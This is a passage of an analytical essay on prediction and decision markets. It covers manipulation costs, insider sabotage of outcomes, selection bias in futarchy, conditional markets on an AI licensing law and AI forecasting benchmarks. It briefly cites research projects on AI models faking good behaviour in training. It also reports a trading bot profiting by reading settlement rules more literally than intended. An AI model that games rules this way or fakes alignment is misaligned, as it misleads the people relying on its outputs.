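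Suppose, for example, that $2,000 of research would reveal whether the right price in the hospital's market is 50 cents or 10. At the opening price of 20 cents, a researcher would expect to make only $833 by trading on the answer, so nobody does the research and the hospital learns nothing. Then the software company pushes the price to 50 cents. Someone who recognises the push can now expect to make $2,760, the original $833 plus the $1,927 that the company loses. The research is now profitable, so someone does it and trades until the price reaches the right value, and the software company's loss unintentionally funds the hospital's forecast.

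Experiments have had mixed results. In a 2006 laboratory study, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter gave some participants a reason to distort the price. The others allowed for this when deciding which offers to accept, and the price was no less accurate. But in a 2013 experiment by Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter, manipulators who had plenty of money and whose only aim was to distort the price ruined the forecasts and misled people who relied on them.

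Laboratory markets usually have a few students trading on artificial questions, so tests on real markets are more informative. The economist Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The bets' effect on the odds seemed to vanish within about 20 minutes.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, got a very different result on Manifold. In each of 817 markets, they randomly raised the price by five percentage points, lowered it by five, or left it alone. Other traders partly reversed these changes, fairly quickly in the first week and more slowly after that, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders, more activity, or a matching market on another platform. A second experiment, with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar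 results.

Rasooly and Rozzi attribute their result to traders learning from the price. Someone who would have estimated 40% sees the price rise to 45% and supposes that another trader has new information. A five-point move also looks plausible, whereas more traders might have bet against a forty-point jump. This helps reconcile the experiment with Hanson's argument, because traders in his model expect a manipulator, while Manifold's users had little reason to suspect one.

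Moving the price five points can change a decision. The hospital prepares if the chance of attack is above 30%. If the true chance is 28%, the software company could push the price to 33 cents at an average cost of about $58, which would lead the hospital to prepare. Because the choice was nearly even, preparing would waste only 0.02L, but that is $20 million if L is $1 billion.

### When influence outgrows liquidity

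Hanson's argument depends on informed people noticing the manipulation and having enough money to trade against it before the decision is made. An important subject doesn't guarantee this. Kalshi's contracts on Covid averaged only $8,000 in trading during the pandemic. A price backed by very little money can therefore influence large decisions.

If L is $1 billion, the hospital would spend $300 million on preparation. Suppose the software company would keep a tenth of that, or $30 million, as profit. It could raise b times 0.193 in losses to its own advantage as long as the total stayed below $30 million. Here is what it would take for the sponsor to make a push from 20 to 50 cents unprofitable through the subsidy alone:

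| b | Manipulator's average loss | Sponsor's average loss without manipulation | Sponsor's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,927 | $833 | $16,094 |
| $1 million | $193,000 | $83,300 | $1.6 million |
| $156 million | $30 million | $13 million | $251 million |

Only the subsidy in the last row would deter the company. It averages $13 million, well below the forecast's $50 million value, but few sponsors could put $251 million in reserve. If the manipulator's prize grows in proportion to L, the subsidy has to grow with it, so importance does raise the cost. Higher stakes still help, but each extra dollar of L adds about 3.7 cents of net value instead of 5.

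Informed traders could instead bet against the company. To hold the price at 50 cents, the company would have to buy every Yes share offered at that price, losing an average of 30 cents on each. It could buy 100 million shares before the plan became unprofitable. The informed traders would need $50 million to take the other side of those bets, twice what Schwarz found in all the markets on the leading AI lab over 26 months.

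Readers can easily overlook how much money backs a price. In October 2026 a 24/7 Wall St. article, *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month*, told investors that the probability was "far too high" to ignore because traders had real money at risk, but it didn't give the amount. There is no sign that anyone manipulated this price. But if it rested on a few thousand dollars, a speculator who had bet against chip makers' shares could have pushed it up cheaply and made far more when the shares fell.

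*ForesightFlow* (2026) argues that informed trades have the greatest consequences just before people coordinate around the price, even if other trades earn more. A manipulator would choose the same moment, because other traders would have little time to respond.

The hospital has defences that cost less than $156 million. It could use the average price over a month, so that the company would have to hold the price up for weeks while others bet against it. It could also compare several exchanges, check how much money it would take to move each price, and keep its 30% threshold secret.

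Criminals planning an attack would want to push the price down. If the right price is 50 cents, it would cost them $1,438 on average to push it to 25 cents, a price at which the hospital would do nothing. The economist Joseph Stiglitz warned in 2003 that manipulation of the Pentagon's planned markets could create a false sense of security or alarm.

### Traders who can change the outcome

A trader can also cause the outcome they bet on. Suppose X plans to launch Y on 30 March, and Yes on a March launch trades at 90 cents. The manager in charge buys 20,000 No contracts for $2,000, decides that Y needs two more days of testing, and collects $20,000 when it comes out on 1 April. The delay looks ordinary to outsiders and makes no difference to most of Y's users.

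More liquidity makes this problem worse. If the manager trades against an LMSR program with b at $10,000 and a starting price of 90 cents, the manager can make at most about $23,000. With b at $156 million, the level that deterred the software company, the manager could make up to $359 million by waiting two days. A sponsor who adds money therefore protects the price only if no trader can easily change the outcome.

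National employment is much harder to change. If there are 2.7 million call-centre jobs in May 2026, the college's contract pays Yes bettors if the estimate for May 2028 is 2.43 million or lower. If the estimate would otherwise be 2.5 million, a trader who has bet on Yes would have to eliminate 70,000 jobs. Even if it would otherwise be 2.44 million, the trader would have to eliminate 10,000. A trader who has bet on No and wants to save 10,000 jobs at $40,000 a year would need $400 million for a single year. Even then, the bureau's three-year samples might not show the full change.

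A statistician who sees the estimate before publication could still bet on it. That would be insider trading but not sabotage, because the statistician would be forecasting a number that employers across the country had produced.

Most other AI questions fall between these two. A developer can withhold a benchmark score until after the deadline. One undecided legislator can sometimes determine whether an AI bill passes. In February 2026, Polymarket listed a contract on which company a crypto researcher would accuse of employing insider traders. The answer depended on that one person's announcement. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Insider-Trading Bet May Have Attracted More Insiders* (2026) reported that well-timed bets on the contract soon raised suspicions of insider trading.

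*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models two people who trade and then take actions that affect the result. Depending on what they believe, either the price reveals their information or they do better by coordinating, which makes the price uninformative. A sponsor looking only at the price couldn't tell which had happened.

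A contract on Y's release date seems to conflict with the federal rule against easily manipulated contracts, which Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer* cites, yet Kalshi has a standard form for such contracts. In practice, exchanges rely on barring insiders from trading, and employment checks may stop X's manager but not the manager's cousin.

Changing the contract can help more. Its payout could start at $1 and fall by a cent for each day until Y's release, instead of being $1 or nothing depending on a deadline. The manager's 20,000 contracts would then gain only $400 from a two-day delay, instead of $20,000. The start-up would still learn roughly when to expect Y, though it could no longer read the probability of a release by 31 March directly from the price.

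The hospital's contract is the most worrying, because criminals could buy Yes and then attack. With b at $10,000 and an opening price of 20 cents, the program would pay them a profit of at most $16,094, which is less than a large ransom. Their buying would also raise the price and warn the hospital. If the market held millions of dollars, they could make more from the bet and hide their purchases among everyone else's. The ability to influence the outcome can also be useful, since a security researcher could buy No, find the flaw that attackers would have used, and profit by helping hospitals fix it.

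For some questions, the people who could sabotage the market are also the best informed. For a contract on a pause in AI research, such as Kalshi's *AIPAUSE*, these people are the leaders of the company that would pause. If they trade, they can profit from their own decision, and the bet might influence what they decide. If they don't trade, the price reflects only outsiders' guesses about what they will do.

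## Markets that compare AI policies

A decision market is meant to show whether a policy, such as a company pausing its AI research, would do any good. It has a separate conditional market for each option, so people can compare a future with the pause to one without it. A price on whether the company will pause doesn't provide that comparison.

Suppose a legislature will vote in June on a law requiring developers to get a licence before they train the most powerful AI models. One legislator wants to know how the law would change the chance of serious harm, which the rules define as a single AI-related incident that does $10 billion of damage within two years. A sponsor opens two markets:

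1. In the first, a Yes pays $1 if the harm happens. If the law fails, the exchange cancels every trade and returns everyone's money.
2. In the second, a Yes also pays $1 if the harm happens, but the exchange cancels every trade if the law passes.

Ana buys a Yes share in the first market for 11 cents. If the legislature rejects the law, she gets her 11 cents back, even if a disaster follows. She therefore only needs to consider what happens if the law passes, and should pay up to the chance of harm in that case.

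The day before the vote, the price is 12 cents in the first market and 22.5 cents in the second. The legislator infers that the law would cut the chance of harm by 10.5 percentage points. That reduction is worth $1.05 billion on average, so if the law costs $50 million, she votes for it.

An exchange can get the same information without cancelling any contracts. Hanson's slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*, describe splitting a dollar into four contracts, which here would be "law and harm", "law and no harm", "no law and harm", and "no law and no harm". If the law has a 50% chance of passing and "law and harm" costs 6 cents, the chance of harm given the law is 6/50, or 12%. *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* recommends this design because traders can do more with contracts that won't be cancelled.

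In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson dates his first post on decision markets to 25 April 1996. He later proposed a form of government based on them, called futarchy. Voters and their representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and the government would adopt whichever policies traders in the markets predicted would raise it.

### How the prices can point the wrong way

The first price is the chance of harm in futures where the law passes. Those futures may differ from the others in more ways than the law, so the difference between the two prices may not be the law's effect, although the legislator assumed it was.

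Suppose the latest AI models may or may not have a dangerous flaw. Traders don't know which, but legislators have seen secret test results that usually reveal it:

| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this case | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the law passes | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of harm without the law | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of harm with the law | 20% | 4% |

The law reduces harm in both cases. Averaged over the two, it reduces the chance from 22.5% to 12%.

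Traders know that legislators will mostly pass the law if they have seen bad news. If it passes, the chance of danger is therefore 90%, and the right price in the first market is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 4% = 18.4%.

If it fails, the chance of danger is only 10%, and the right price in the second market is

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 5% = 8.5%.

A legislator who read these prices as the law's effect would conclude that it more than doubles the chance of harm. The law itself lowers the price by 18.1 points, but its passage is also evidence of higher risk, which raises the price by 28 points, for a net rise of 9.9. No trader can profit by correcting this, because someone who sold Yes in the first market at 12 cents, the true average effect, would lose an average of 6.4 cents per contract whenever the trade was not canceled.

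Hanson calls this decision selection bias. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, described the problem in general terms. *Prediction market does not imply causation*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, compared it to mistaking correlation for causation. For example, people with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But people with high levels also tend to be richer and thinner, and randomised trials suggest that taking vitamin D reduces the risk of death by much less.

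### Hanson's reply

Dynomight returned to the subject in June 2025 with *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, which started a long argument. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies that the bias arises only if traders set the prices before new information comes out and somebody then uses that information to decide. If the traders get the information first, they can't learn anything more from the decision.

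In the licensing example, suppose the test results become public the day before the vote. If they show danger, the prices will move to 20 cents with the law and 40 without. If they don't, the prices will move to 4 cents with the law and 5 without. The law looks helpful in both cases because the price is lower with it.

Hanson has recommended since 2006 that people who have the decision-makers' information be allowed to trade, and that speculators know exactly when the decision will be made. His post *Decision Selection Bias* adds that a sponsor could pay more for information just before then, to draw out what traders are still holding back. He illustrates the bias with a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive, and argues from a range of similar cases that the bias would rarely change the market's advice.

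It's less rare in the licensing example. Suppose some legislators' aides trade on the test results, but not enough to settle the matter. Here is what the markets would show at various levels of knowledge:

| Traders' estimate of the chance of danger | Price with the law | Price without it | True chance with the law | True chance without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.0% | 5.4% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
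| 50% | 18.4% | 8.5% | 12.0% | 22.5% |
| 80% | 19.6% | 15.8% | 16.8% | 33.0% |
| 90% | 19.8% | 22.5% | 18.4% | 36.5% |
| 100% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Even when traders are 80% sure of the danger, market prices still make the law look harmful. At 90%, prices make it look beneficial, but by only 2.7 points when the actual benefit is 18.1. Hanson's remedy works if traders learn nearly everything the legislators know, but learning only part of it may not be enough.

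It would also be awkward to apply, because an aide who traded on a secret briefing could be breaking the same American rules that bar employees from betting on their company's plans. Publishing the test results would be simpler, but some results may be too dangerous to publish.

As another remedy, Astral Codex Ten proposed in January 2026 opening two more markets on what the first two markets' prices will be the day before the vote. If the test results will be public by then, the first market's price that day is equally likely to be 20 or 4 cents, so a contract on it should cost 12 cents today. A contract on the second market's price should cost 22.5 cents, and the legislator gets the true averages months ahead. The blog acknowledges that this method can't correct for anything still hidden the day before the vote. If the test results are still secret then, the first two prices will again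 be 18.4 and 8.5 cents, and the extra markets will predict those prices.

If the danger will eventually become public, even years later, a sponsor can ask about it directly. Four conditional markets could cover harm with and without the law, both if the models turn out to have the flaw and if they don't. The prices would be 20 cents with the law and 40 without it if the models have the flaw, and 4 and 5 cents if they don't. Statisticians control for income in vitamin studies in much the same way and, like the sponsor, can only control for factors they have thought of.

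### Putting the market in charge

A futarchy would let market prices decide, so it wouldn't have legislators with secret briefings. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that the bias would still remain. In its example, two coins each have a market on whether they will land heads. When the markets close, the exchange flips the coin with the higher price and cancels all trades on the other. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads.

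Coin A is slightly better, but a trader should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, other people may find out and bid up its price, and the trader will win. If it always lands tails, they will push the price down, and she will get her money back.

Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, tested this with play money. The nature of coin B would become public a day before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, traders soon pushed B to about 90%. The newsletter compares the problem to gerrymandering, a serious flaw in elections that good design can limit.

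By the close of Bailey's test, everyone would know the truth about B, so the final prices would be right. Dynomight therefore suggested a harder version in which, each day, the market has a 1 in 30 chance of closing and an equal chance of revealing B's nature. Of 100 such markets, 50 close before the reveal, and the exchange flips B in all of them. In the other 50, it flips B only in the 29.5 where B turns out to be the always-heads coin. B lands heads in 59 of these 79.5 flips, so it should trade at 74 cents from the start. When the market closes before the reveal, the exchange flips B, which has a 59% chance of heads, instead of A, which has a 60% chance, a loss of only one point. But B would still trade above A if A had a 70% chance of heads, and flipping B would then lower the chance of heads by 11 points.

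Hanson accepts that the prices in both versions are badly biased. He proposes adding a third option, waiting. Just before each possible closing time, people would trade on flipping A, flipping B, and deciding later. A legislature could similarly open markets on passing the licensing law now, rejecting it now, and postponing the vote until further tests are done.

The AI researcher Nate Soares made a different objection in the comments on dynomight's post. He argued that a trader who buys enough of B to push it from just below A to just above it can't treat B's lead as a sign that others know something, because she created the lead herself. Dynomight agrees that a trader who knows she is the last to bid should bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the final second.

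Even a perfectly informed trader may prefer the worse decision. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites Othman and Sandholm's proof of this for certain kinds of decision market. Suppose the legislature has promised to follow whichever licensing market has the lower price of harm. The price is 14 cents with the law and 10 cents without it, but an expert knows that the correct prices are 12 and 22.5 cents. If she corrects both, the law passes, the exchange cancels her trades in the market without the law, and she earns only on the small correction in the other market. With an automated market maker whose liquidity setting, b, is $10,000, she makes about $17 on average. If she instead raises the price without the law from 10 to just 13.9 cents, the law fails, her trades stand, and she expects to make about $398.

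Dynomight also offers a proof that no change in the payout formula can make everyone bid honestly. This is because a contract that refunds its buyer if the law fails to pass pays the same amount whatever the law would have done, so nobody can profit from knowing what its effects would have been. One commenter replied that a sponsor needs only the right ranking of the options, not their exact effects, but in the licensing example the ranking is wrong too.

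*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* goes further and argues that traders will create the bias themselves. Its main example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square, which would do slightly more harm than good. If traders believe that a market would approve such a project only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for contracts that depend on approval, so the proposal passes. A useful emergency measure, such as a bailout, could fail because approving it would signal a crisis. By this reasoning, a futarchy would be biased against any AI law that people associate with danger.

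The essay's mathematical model assumes that approval coincides with good times and doesn't derive this from how people trade. In the last minutes before a market closes, traders can usually see which option will win, so they can learn little about the economy from the result. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger for a market that has informed traders and decides automatically at an announced time. Legislatures, however, debate for months and learn things along the way, so the critics' warning applies to almost any market that only advises on an AI law.

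### Deciding some cases at random

Medical researchers separate cause from correlation by assigning treatments at random. A legislature could do the same by deciding one vote in twenty with a coin flip.

This achieves almost nothing if trades stand after every vote. The law would then pass 88% of the time when there is danger and 12% when there isn't, and the prices would be 18.1 and 9.2 cents instead of 18.4 and 8.5. The coin would have to decide nearly half of all votes before the prices favoured the law.

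The better method is to cancel all trades unless the coin decided the vote. The coin's result doesn't depend on the danger, so the prices would be 12 and 22.5 cents, the true averages. The legislators could then use these prices in the other 19 votes.

The chance of harm is 17.25% when the vote is decided by coin flip and 13.45% when legislators follow their briefings, a difference worth $380 million. Using the coin in one vote in twenty therefore costs $19 million per vote on average. If legislators responded to the prices by passing the law in all other votes, the legislature would still be about $95 million better off per vote, after paying for the law.

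Traders would find such a market frustrating, because the bets in each half stand only one time in forty. If research costs $50,000, the sponsor has to offer a reward of $2 million to make up for how rarely it pays. The average cost is the same, but the sponsor needs far more money in reserve. A sponsor with many similar decisions could promise to settle the market on only one of them, chosen at random, so that traders could use the same money in every market.

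Manipulation also becomes cheaper. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a company bidding for a government contract. Trades stand 1% of the time. Otherwise they are cancelled, and officials follow the higher price in four cases out of five. The company risks its stake only 0.5% of the time but wins the contract 79% of the time, so it could afford to stake nearly 160 times what the contract is worth. Other traders would have little reason to bet against it, because correcting a price that is 20% too low would earn them 0.1% on average, barely more than a week's interest.

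*Decision Selection Bias* suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a futarchy would otherwise adopt. Hanson expects this to do much less harm than adopting random changes. A reader of the post pointed out that it works only if one of the markets is conditional on the rejection being random. The price of harm would then be 36.5 cents if the licensing law is randomly rejected and 18.4 cents if it passes. Legislators wanted the law in both cases, so the comparison is fair and shows the full 18.1-point benefit. But it doesn't show whether to pass the law when legislators oppose it.

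Each of those random rejections would cost $1.8 billion on average, and a legislature would probably struggle to justify a random choice to the victims of a disaster. Randomisation is more practical for small decisions that come up often. Hanson's examples in a 2014 conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy include an aid organisation choosing among water projects. An AI regulator could also use it to decide which of a hundred similar models to inspect more closely.

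### What trials have shown

No legislature has used a decision market to choose an AI law. The nearest trial is in AI safety research. The start-up Geodesic opened play-money markets on Manifold to choose three of nine projects for a training programme in Cambridge (*AI Safety Research Futarchy*, 2025). Traders forecast whether each project would lead to a popular post on the forum LessWrong, a paper within nine months, acceptance at a leading conference, and ten citations within a year.

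Bailey found a flaw in the scoring. Geodesic averaged all the forecasts, even though some were conditional on others. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, and that paper would have a 50% chance of getting into a conference and a 50% chance of getting ten citations. Project B has only a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would certainly achieve both. The forecasts add up to 180 for A and 220 for B, so B has the higher average and wins, even though A is twice as likely to end up with a conference paper. Geodesic agreed that this was a bit silly but thought such cases unlikely, and kept the rule because people could easily see which project was leading.

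The traders picked three projects, on whether AI models that fake good behaviour in training keep their original goals, whether models can monitor their own thinking, and whether models resist extending what they have learned to tasks that people can't oversee well. Geodesic didn't choose any projects at random, and cancelled the markets on the six it rejected. The trial can therefore show how accurate the forecasts for the chosen projects were, but not whether the rejected projects would have done better.

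A lighter test on Manifold was a match of rock, paper, scissors against a user called Tumbles, who committed to a move before each round. For each of the three possible moves, traders bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played that move. Manifold played the traders' favourite each time and won 4–3. Choosing at random would win such a match half the time, so the result is hardly evidence that the markets helped.

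Ford ran conditional markets in the mid-2000s on whether particular car features would interest customers if the company tested them. Economists who studied the programme found that traders were far too optimistic about the weaker features. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests this was selection bias, since traders may have assumed Ford would test only promising ideas. But Ford later told the economists that it had never shown some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those markets. If so, traders lost nothing by being optimistic about them.

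Metaculus offers pairs of conditional questions, which ask forecasters for the chance of an event if a condition holds and if it doesn't. The site scores only the question whose condition comes true. Forecasters don't tie up any money, so it is practical to ask about many AI policies this way, but the answers are conditional probabilities, which don't by themselves show a policy's effect. A forecaster who thinks that countries regulate AI after accidents should give a higher chance of harm where there is regulation, even without thinking that regulation causes harm.

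Some crypto organisations go further and use conditional markets to make their decisions. MetaDAO, for example, compares the price of its own token in two markets, one where trades stand if a proposal passes and one where they stand if it fails. The method suits these organisations unusually well because the token's price is an obvious measure of success, it is available immediately, and the market prices can settle the decision automatically. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* makes an exception for them because a token's value depends largely on confidence, so a proposal that merely signals confidence may really raise it.

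They have still needed human judgment. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer can push the pass price above the fail price without adding the corresponding value, and concludes that a secure system still needs people to review proposals. An AI law would be even harder to judge, since nobody could quickly look up its effect on public safety.

### When a law is unlikely to pass

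Many proposals for governing AI have little chance of becoming law, so markets conditional on their passing attract few trades. Suppose the licensing law has a 5% chance of passing. The price of harm with the law is 18 cents, but Ana knows it should be 12. She can buy a No share for 82 cents that is worth 88, a gain of 6 cents. The trade stands only if the law passes, so her expected gain is 0.3 cents. The same 82 cents would earn 0.8 cents in a savings account paying 4% a year during the three months before the vote.

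The four-contract design has a similar problem. "Law and harm" should cost 5% of 12 cents, or 0.6 cents, which is below Kalshi's minimum price of 1 cent. A legislator who divided 1 cent by the law's 5-cent price would get a 20% chance of harm instead of 12%.

Unlikely laws also tend to have the worst selection bias. A legislature would halt all frontier AI development next month only if something terrible had just happened or was about to. The market price of a bet on harm, conditional on a halt, would therefore be high, even if everyone agreed that a halt would reduce harm.

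### Who chooses the measure of harm

Somebody has to define harm before anyone can trade on it. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) points out that in crypto organisations a handful of people may set the objective and the way to measure it, even if members then approve them in a routine vote. The same could happen with an AI law, and the choice of measure can determine which policy wins.

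Suppose the sponsor of the licensing market replaces the $10 billion incident with the number of AI accidents reported to the government. Without the law, there would be 100 accidents, and companies would report 30 of them. The law would reduce accidents to 60 but make companies report 48 of them. Traders would correctly forecast more reports with the law than without it, and a legislator might reject the law for that reason.

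Any single measure also leaves things out. A market on large disasters doesn't count medicines delayed because a developer was waiting for a licence, or small firms that can't afford to apply for one. A developer would probably want the sponsor to count only harm that a court has attributed to AI, while a campaigner might want every complaint included. Futarchy relies on voters and their representatives being able to settle such disagreements in advance and put the answer into a formula.

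A legislator who only wants advice can ask for separate pairs of markets on disasters, the number of new medicines, and the number of firms developing AI, then decide for herself how much each outcome matters instead of using a formula. But each pair needs its own rules and subsidy, and a pair with very few traders could mislead her.

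## AI systems as forecasters and traders

A legislator whose markets attract too few traders can now ask an AI system for a forecast instead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking one in July 2026 whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system, made by Schwarz's company FutureSearch, took five minutes, cost $8, and cited 212 sources. It estimated a 7% chance. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%.

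### From a question to a probability

These systems usually put an ordinary language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program called a scaffold, which leads it through the steps of a forecast. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the scaffold built by the company Cassi AI generates smaller questions and search queries, retrieves news, and discards whatever is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives the final probability.

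Metaculus runs simpler bots to compare the underlying models. Each bot searches for news and follows a prompt of about 30 lines, with instructions to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how the event could happen or fail to happen. It does this five times and combines the results.

Suppose the bot is forecasting whether an AI bill will pass this year. It might start from the base rate, meaning how often bills at that stage pass, and adjust it for the news. If its five estimates are 15%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 60%, and the 60% came from misreading an article, that error has little effect on the median, which is 20%.

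### Whether AI has caught up

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the date at November 2026.

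In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one between them about 41% of the time. For the entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%. Half of ForecastBench's questions concern published data, such as share prices, and AI had matched the superforecasters on those in May. The other half come from forecasting platforms and more often require judgment about one-off events. Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecasters on the platform questions.

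Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, since it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the objection is fair. The 39 human forecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and by August 2026, 57 of their platform questions and 521 of their data questions had settled. The newest AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust the scores for difficulty. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

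Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions in the same season. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, with a team of the ten best bots. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A negative score means the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the average scores, and the last column below converts them into probabilities:

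| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' typical probability where the professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The professionals' lead in summer was far too small to distinguish from luck, and so was their lead in spring, when the two teams shared 99 questions. The spring data are compatible with anything from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4. Even if the professionals' true lead were 4.9 points, the bots would typically have given 67% where the professionals gave 70%, which would change few decisions.

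The best individual people may still be slightly ahead. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. In the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, bots held first place and five of the top ten places on 20 August, while the contest was still running. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports these standings and says that AI is now close to human performance. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete.

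AI systems have therefore roughly matched the best human forecasters, about when the institute expected. It is unclear whether they will go much further. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from unforeseeable chance events. A tie is consistent with that prediction, but AI would also tie with people on its way to a large lead. The blog expects the answer to be clear within two years.

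### Leaked answers and borrowed prices

The answer to any question about the past may be in a language model's training data. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid this problem by using only questions about events that haven't happened yet. Metaculus also hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and gives the bots only an hour and a half to answer each question.

Tests on past events are less reliable, even if the model's training ended before the event, because a search engine may return an article written afterwards. The AIA Forecaster system scored 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for superforecasters, but about 1.65% of its search results leaked later information. The difference in scores is so small that a few leaked answers could decide which one looks better.

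In its main tournament, ForecastBench gives AI systems the market price or crowd forecast for each question taken from a forecasting platform, as it stood ten days before their own forecast is due. The superforecasters saw these numbers too, so the comparison between people and AI systems is fair in that respect. But a high score doesn't show that a system could forecast well without them.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the institute's data, measured how much market prices help AI forecasters. ForecastBench tests some plain models, which have no search tools, both with and without the prices. On its scale, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one that always answers 50% scores 50. The plain models typically scored 51.5 without prices and 68.1 with them. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6.

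Dominus also found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, and that none did significantly better after allowing for the number of tests. This is a harsh standard because the market price used for comparison is from the day forecasts were due, ten days after the price in the prompt. But 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard would have done at least as well by copying the older price. Systems with good search tools may depend on prices much less than plain models. The results still give reason to doubt that AI forecasts would stay as accurate if the markets closed.

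### What an $8 answer does to a market's value

The hospital's market on AI-enabled attacks was worth 0.05L, where L is the possible loss, and cost $10,833 on average. Its value exceeded its average cost if L was above about $217,000. That calculation assumed that the hospital had no better estimate than its own, which was 20%.

Suppose the hospital first spends $8 on an AI forecast, which has a one in four chance of being 40% and will otherwise be about 13%. The hospital should prepare if the chance of attacks is above 30%, so it prepares only if the forecast is 40%. The AI forecast is worth 0.025L, half as much as the market.

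A market could still move the estimate the rest of the way, to 50% or 10%, but this would add only the remaining 0.025L. The sponsor could save a little by opening the market at the AI system's estimate, which would lower the average cost to about $10,460. The market would then pay for itself only if L were above $418,000. A hospital with $300,000 at risk would therefore no longer find the market worth paying for, although it was before. A hospital with $1 billion at risk would still gain almost $25 million.

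High stakes make the market worth running only if its traders know something that the AI system can't find. If the $8 forecast already reflected everything the traders knew, the market would be worth nothing to the hospital, no matter how large L was.

Many small decisions get a useful forecast for the first time. A hospital with $100,000 at risk could never justify a market of its own but would gain $2,500 on average from the AI forecast.

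### Replacement or rescue

Schwarz expects AI forecasters to replace markets for most people who want information. He argues in Asterisk that AI forecasters avoid insider trading, disputed settlements and shortages of traders, and that people can ask them to explain an answer or suggest what to do about it. They can also discuss questions too vague for a contract. Schwarz sells AI forecasts, so he has an interest in this outcome. In January 2024, his company's bots beat most human traders in a play-money market, using models that now look primitive.

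In January 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, similarly suggested that markets might prove useful mainly as training data, a testing ground and a source of prize money for AI forecasters, and then "wither away" into sports betting. However, AI systems may still need fresh prices. Tournaments could continue to supply questions and scores, but not the knowledge of people who trade only for the money.

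The essay *How AI will save prediction markets* takes the opposite view, arguing that AI traders cost little to run and can work on any subject, so a much smaller subsidy would be enough to make a neglected market accurate.

The saving could be large in the hospital's market, where the sponsor had to risk losing up to $966,000 when finding out about the attacks took $50,000 of research. Suppose ten bots could each do the research for $8, and each had a one in ten chance of trading first. An expected reward of $80 for trading first would be enough to attract them, and the sponsor's largest possible loss would fall to about $1,500. Drafting, listing and settling the market would still cost $10,000, unless AI reduced that cost too.

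But if all ten bots run the same search, the price will match the answer the hospital could have bought for $8. A neglected market is justified only if its price is more accurate than a direct AI forecast, which requires traders with different information or better methods.

AI traders are already looking for pricing mistakes. Preseen's founder told Alexander that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. These figures are the founder's own. He didn't expect to repeat the gain, because the system had taken most of the easy money and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

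Some of this profitable trading may do little for people who want forecasts. When the owner of CalibratedGhosts, a bot that trades on Manifold, asked why it was successful, the bot attributed its success to reading settlement rules more literally than people do. Such trading makes the price a better forecast of how the contract will settle, but if the rules are badly written, it can make the price a worse answer to the question readers have in mind.

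### What a market could still add

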